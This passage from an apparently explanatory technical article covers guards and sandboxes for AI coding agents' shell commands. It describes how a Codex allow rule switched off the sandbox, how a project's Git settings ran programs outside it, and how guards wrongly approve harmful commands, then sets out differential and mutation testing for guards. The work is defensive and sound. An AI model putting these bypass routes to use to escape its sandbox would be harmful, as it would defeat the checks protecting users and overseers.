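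Zou and colleagues argue that neither the guard nor the operating system is sufficient alone, because a guard that examines only the tool call cannot determine what the tool's code will do, and the operating system cannot determine why a program is writing a file. AgentKernel uses the policy to choose the limits and the operating system to enforce them.

The design depends on the quality of the list. If the tool declares too much and nobody else narrows it, the limits will permit harmful actions. The design also assumes that the agent has no other route to its tools, models and storage, which is hard to guarantee when it runs on an ordinary computer with saved passwords. eBPF has only limited support on Windows and macOS. Zou and colleagues list performance and security measurements under realistic conditions as future work, so AgentKernel remains a proposed architecture, whereas CARE and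 ShellPlan have test results.

### Why approval must not loosen the sandbox

These designs can support one another because they fail for different reasons. A team could let ShellPlan run the commands its grammar covers, use a guard like CARE to screen the rest before a person decides, and run everything in a sandbox. The combination is weaker if the guard's verdict can change the sandbox.

If the sandbox stays on, a command that the guard wrongly approves can have only the effects that the sandbox permits. Suppose a guard approves 4% of harmful commands, and the sandbox would stop 90% of those. Then 0.4% of harmful commands succeed. If approval switches the sandbox off, as a matching allow rule did in Codex, 4% succeed. The sandbox would then protect only against commands that the guard had not approved, many of which never run.

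The reverse dependence is easier to justify. Claude Code asks fewer questions when its sandbox is on, which is reasonable for damage that the sandbox can prevent, such as a change to a file elsewhere on the computer. The sandbox doesn't justify skipping questions about actions inside $K$, where the guard is the only protection.

Some legitimate commands need more access, for instance to install a package. The user can grant this access in a separate decision that names the folder or server and lasts for one command. Approving the command's text should not grant the extra access, and the prompt should show it.

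Adding a better guard can also remove the sandbox by accident. Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex as an external tool, and ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had succeeded against Codex alone. But ShellPlan's process ran outside Codex's sandbox, although as a user with few rights. Developers who copy this arrangement should give the new process its own sandbox. The same trial showed that an agent program can act before any guard is involved. When Codex started in an untrusted project, its own Git check ran a program specified in the project's settings, outside the sandbox and before the model proposed anything. Only a sandbox around the whole agent program would cover such actions.

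### Testing a guard against its tool

Li gave the same input to a checker and to Bash, a method called differential testing. Developers can routinely test their own guards this way.

1. *State the policy as effects.* List the programs that may start, the files that may change and the servers that may receive data. If the policy is only a list of text patterns, the test cannot reveal what the patterns miss.
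2. *Collect varied inputs.* Use commands from recorded sessions, options from program manuals, unusual combinations of grammar and every failure found so far. Include harmless commands with the same unusual features.
3. *Start from the same state.* Restore the test machine's files before each run. In one of Jing's rounds, damage left over from an earlier round produced what looked like a fault in the guard.
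4. *Run the guard and the tool on the same text.* Use the real versions of both, in an isolated container with no network and no valuable data, and record which programs start and which files change. Keep the records where the tested commands cannot reach them. One of Jing's test scripts erased the log, and with it 47 earlier results.
5. *Compare the verdict with the effects.* When they disagree, check the test case before blaming the guard. An audit by Jing initially suggested 30 over-allows, but nine came from mistakes in converting the cases from Windows to Linux, and 11 from cases in which the converted command no longer contained the attack.
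6. *Confirm that the sandbox is on.* Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues try actions that the limits should block, try to get around the limits, and try actions that should still work. If a check fails, the run does not start. A developer should repeat these checks on commands that the guard has approved, because a fault like the one in Codex appears only there.

Let $H$ be the inputs with a prohibited effect, $B$ the inputs with only permitted effects, and $V$ the inputs that the guard approves. Two rates describe the result:

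$$\text{over-allow rate}=\frac{|V\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{needless escalation rate}=\frac{|B\setminus V|}{|B|}.$$

The second rate also counts harmless commands that the guard refuses outright. Developers need to report both rates. Jing's enforcement test compared two settings. One blocked only the scripts that the guard would deny, while the stricter one also blocked those it would refer to a person. Both settings stopped all 25 prohibited effects, but the stricter one also blocked all eight harmless scripts because the guard flagged comments and other standard lines that the test generator had put around each command. Once Jing removed those lines, the stricter setting blocked no harmless scripts.

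Good rates can also mean that the tests are too easy. To find out, Jing made 50 changes to the guard's rules, one at a time, and reran the tests after each. The tests detected 46 of the changes. Three of the other four pointed to missing test cases, such as one in which the user's declared path contains a symbolic link. This technique, called mutation testing, is a useful check on any tests that a guard passes without errors.

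The results apply only to the versions tested, so developers should repeat the test after every update to the guard, its parser, the shell or an allowed program. If an update adds an option, a positive specification safely escalates it. But if an update changes the meaning of an option already on the list, the guard will keep approving it. In Li's first scan of program options, ShellPlan and the installed program differed in nine cases on whether an option takes the next word. Developers should also record new sessions when they change the model or agent program, since the new one may write its commands differently, as OpenHands did with `cd`.
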